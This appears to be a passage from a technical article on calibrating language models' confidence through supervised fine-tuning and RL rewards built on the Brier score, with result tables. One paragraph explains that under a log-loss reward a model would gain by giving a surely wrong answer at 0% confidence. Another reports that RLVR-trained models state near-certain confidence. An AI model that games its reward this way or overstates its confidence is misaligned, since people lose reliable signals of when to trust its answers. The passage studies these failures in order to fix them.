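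The fine-tuning in the table is ordinary SFT on the letter of the correct answer, despite its name. Xiao and colleagues designed an extra term to penalize calibration error but left it out here because it made little difference. Returning to the correct answers as the training target was enough to repair most of the damage to calibration.

More intensive fine-tuning, which also trained on the text of the questions, raised the Tulu model's accuracy from 62% to 83%, but its calibration error was 0.090 even with the extra term. Training on the extra term alone reduced calibration error almost to zero and accuracy to 25%, the level of random guessing. A model that assigns 25% to every option is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify the correct answer.

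### Confidence stated in words

A model can also state its confidence in the text, and this can differ from the probability it assigns to the answer. In the 70/30 example, a model could answer A 99% of the time and add "70% sure" each time, so its stated confidence would be calibrated even though its token probabilities were not.

SFT on human text doesn't guarantee that the model's stated confidence is calibrated. The model trained with log loss learns how often writers say they are 90% sure, but those writers may know more than the model does.

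Stated confidence is often far too high. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 0.329 on a humor-rating task. Temperature scaling lowered the error to 0.136, while Platt scaling, which can also shift all the confidences up or down, lowered it to 0.031.

The corrected confidence scores were still not very informative. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.235, compared with 0.25 for always stating 50%.

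### RL with a proper scoring rule

RL can train calibrated token probabilities if the reward is a suitable one. Suppose a model samples option a with probability p(a), and let c(a) be 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward is c(a) − p(a), held fixed during the update, the average gradient is

Σ p(a) [c(a) − p(a)] ∇log p(a) = −½ ∇ Σ [p(a) − c(a)]²

The sum on the right is a Brier score over all the options. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so this form of RL has the same optimum as log loss, where the model's probabilities match the true ones. In the 70/30 example, the average reward is 0.7 − q for A and q − 0.7 for B. The two are equal only at q = 0.7, where training stops.

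*SanSi* (2026) used this reward to train a model that chooses between fixed options. Over three random seeds, its calibration error was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for supervised training, and accuracy was similar. Three seeds can't establish that RL is better, but the result shows that sampling from the model and following a policy gradient need not cause overconfidence. *Narrow Decision Models* points out that when the right answer is known, a trainer can minimize the scoring rule directly and avoid the sampling noise.

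That reward needs the probability of each option, which is impractical to compute when a model reasons at length before answering. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state a confidence q after its answer, and use the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

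Log loss would not work in place of the Brier term. If the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, its average reward would be p minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. On a question it would get right half the time, the model would therefore earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which has a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough. Rewarding calibration alone has the same problem, even with the Brier score.

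They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Calibration error is for stated confidence unless the table gives another source.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
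|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RLVR lowered calibration error on HotpotQA, but only because the model was right more often. The remaining error of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, which implies that the model stated nearly 100% confidence every time. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

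Token probabilities were no more reliable. The reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens are highly probable whether or not the reasoning was sound.

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its HotpotQA error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On unfamiliar datasets, the model trained with the combined reward still had a large error of 0.21.

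The combined reward does not make the model's answers more varied. In the 70/30 example, answering A with a calibrated confidence of 70% earns 0.49 on average, and answering B with a calibrated confidence of 30% earns 0.09. The gap is still 0.4, so RL pushes the model toward A as strongly as before.

Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy. They argue that in an overconfident model, the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict when correct responses tend to be the confident ones. Their method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward updates only its own tokens. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it matched GRPO's accuracy, was 4.3 points more accurate than the method of Damani and colleagues, and had a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B. These findings don't contradict the proof for the combined reward,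 which describes the best possible policy but not how training reaches it.

The starting model can also limit what RL achieves. If a model almost always states 95%, it rarely samples a lower number, so RL has few chances to reward one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a round of SFT before RL. This round takes its confidence targets from the model's own sampled answers and trains only on the stated confidence, so the model doesn't learn to imitate wrong reasoning. It improved calibration across 16 benchmarks with several RL methods.
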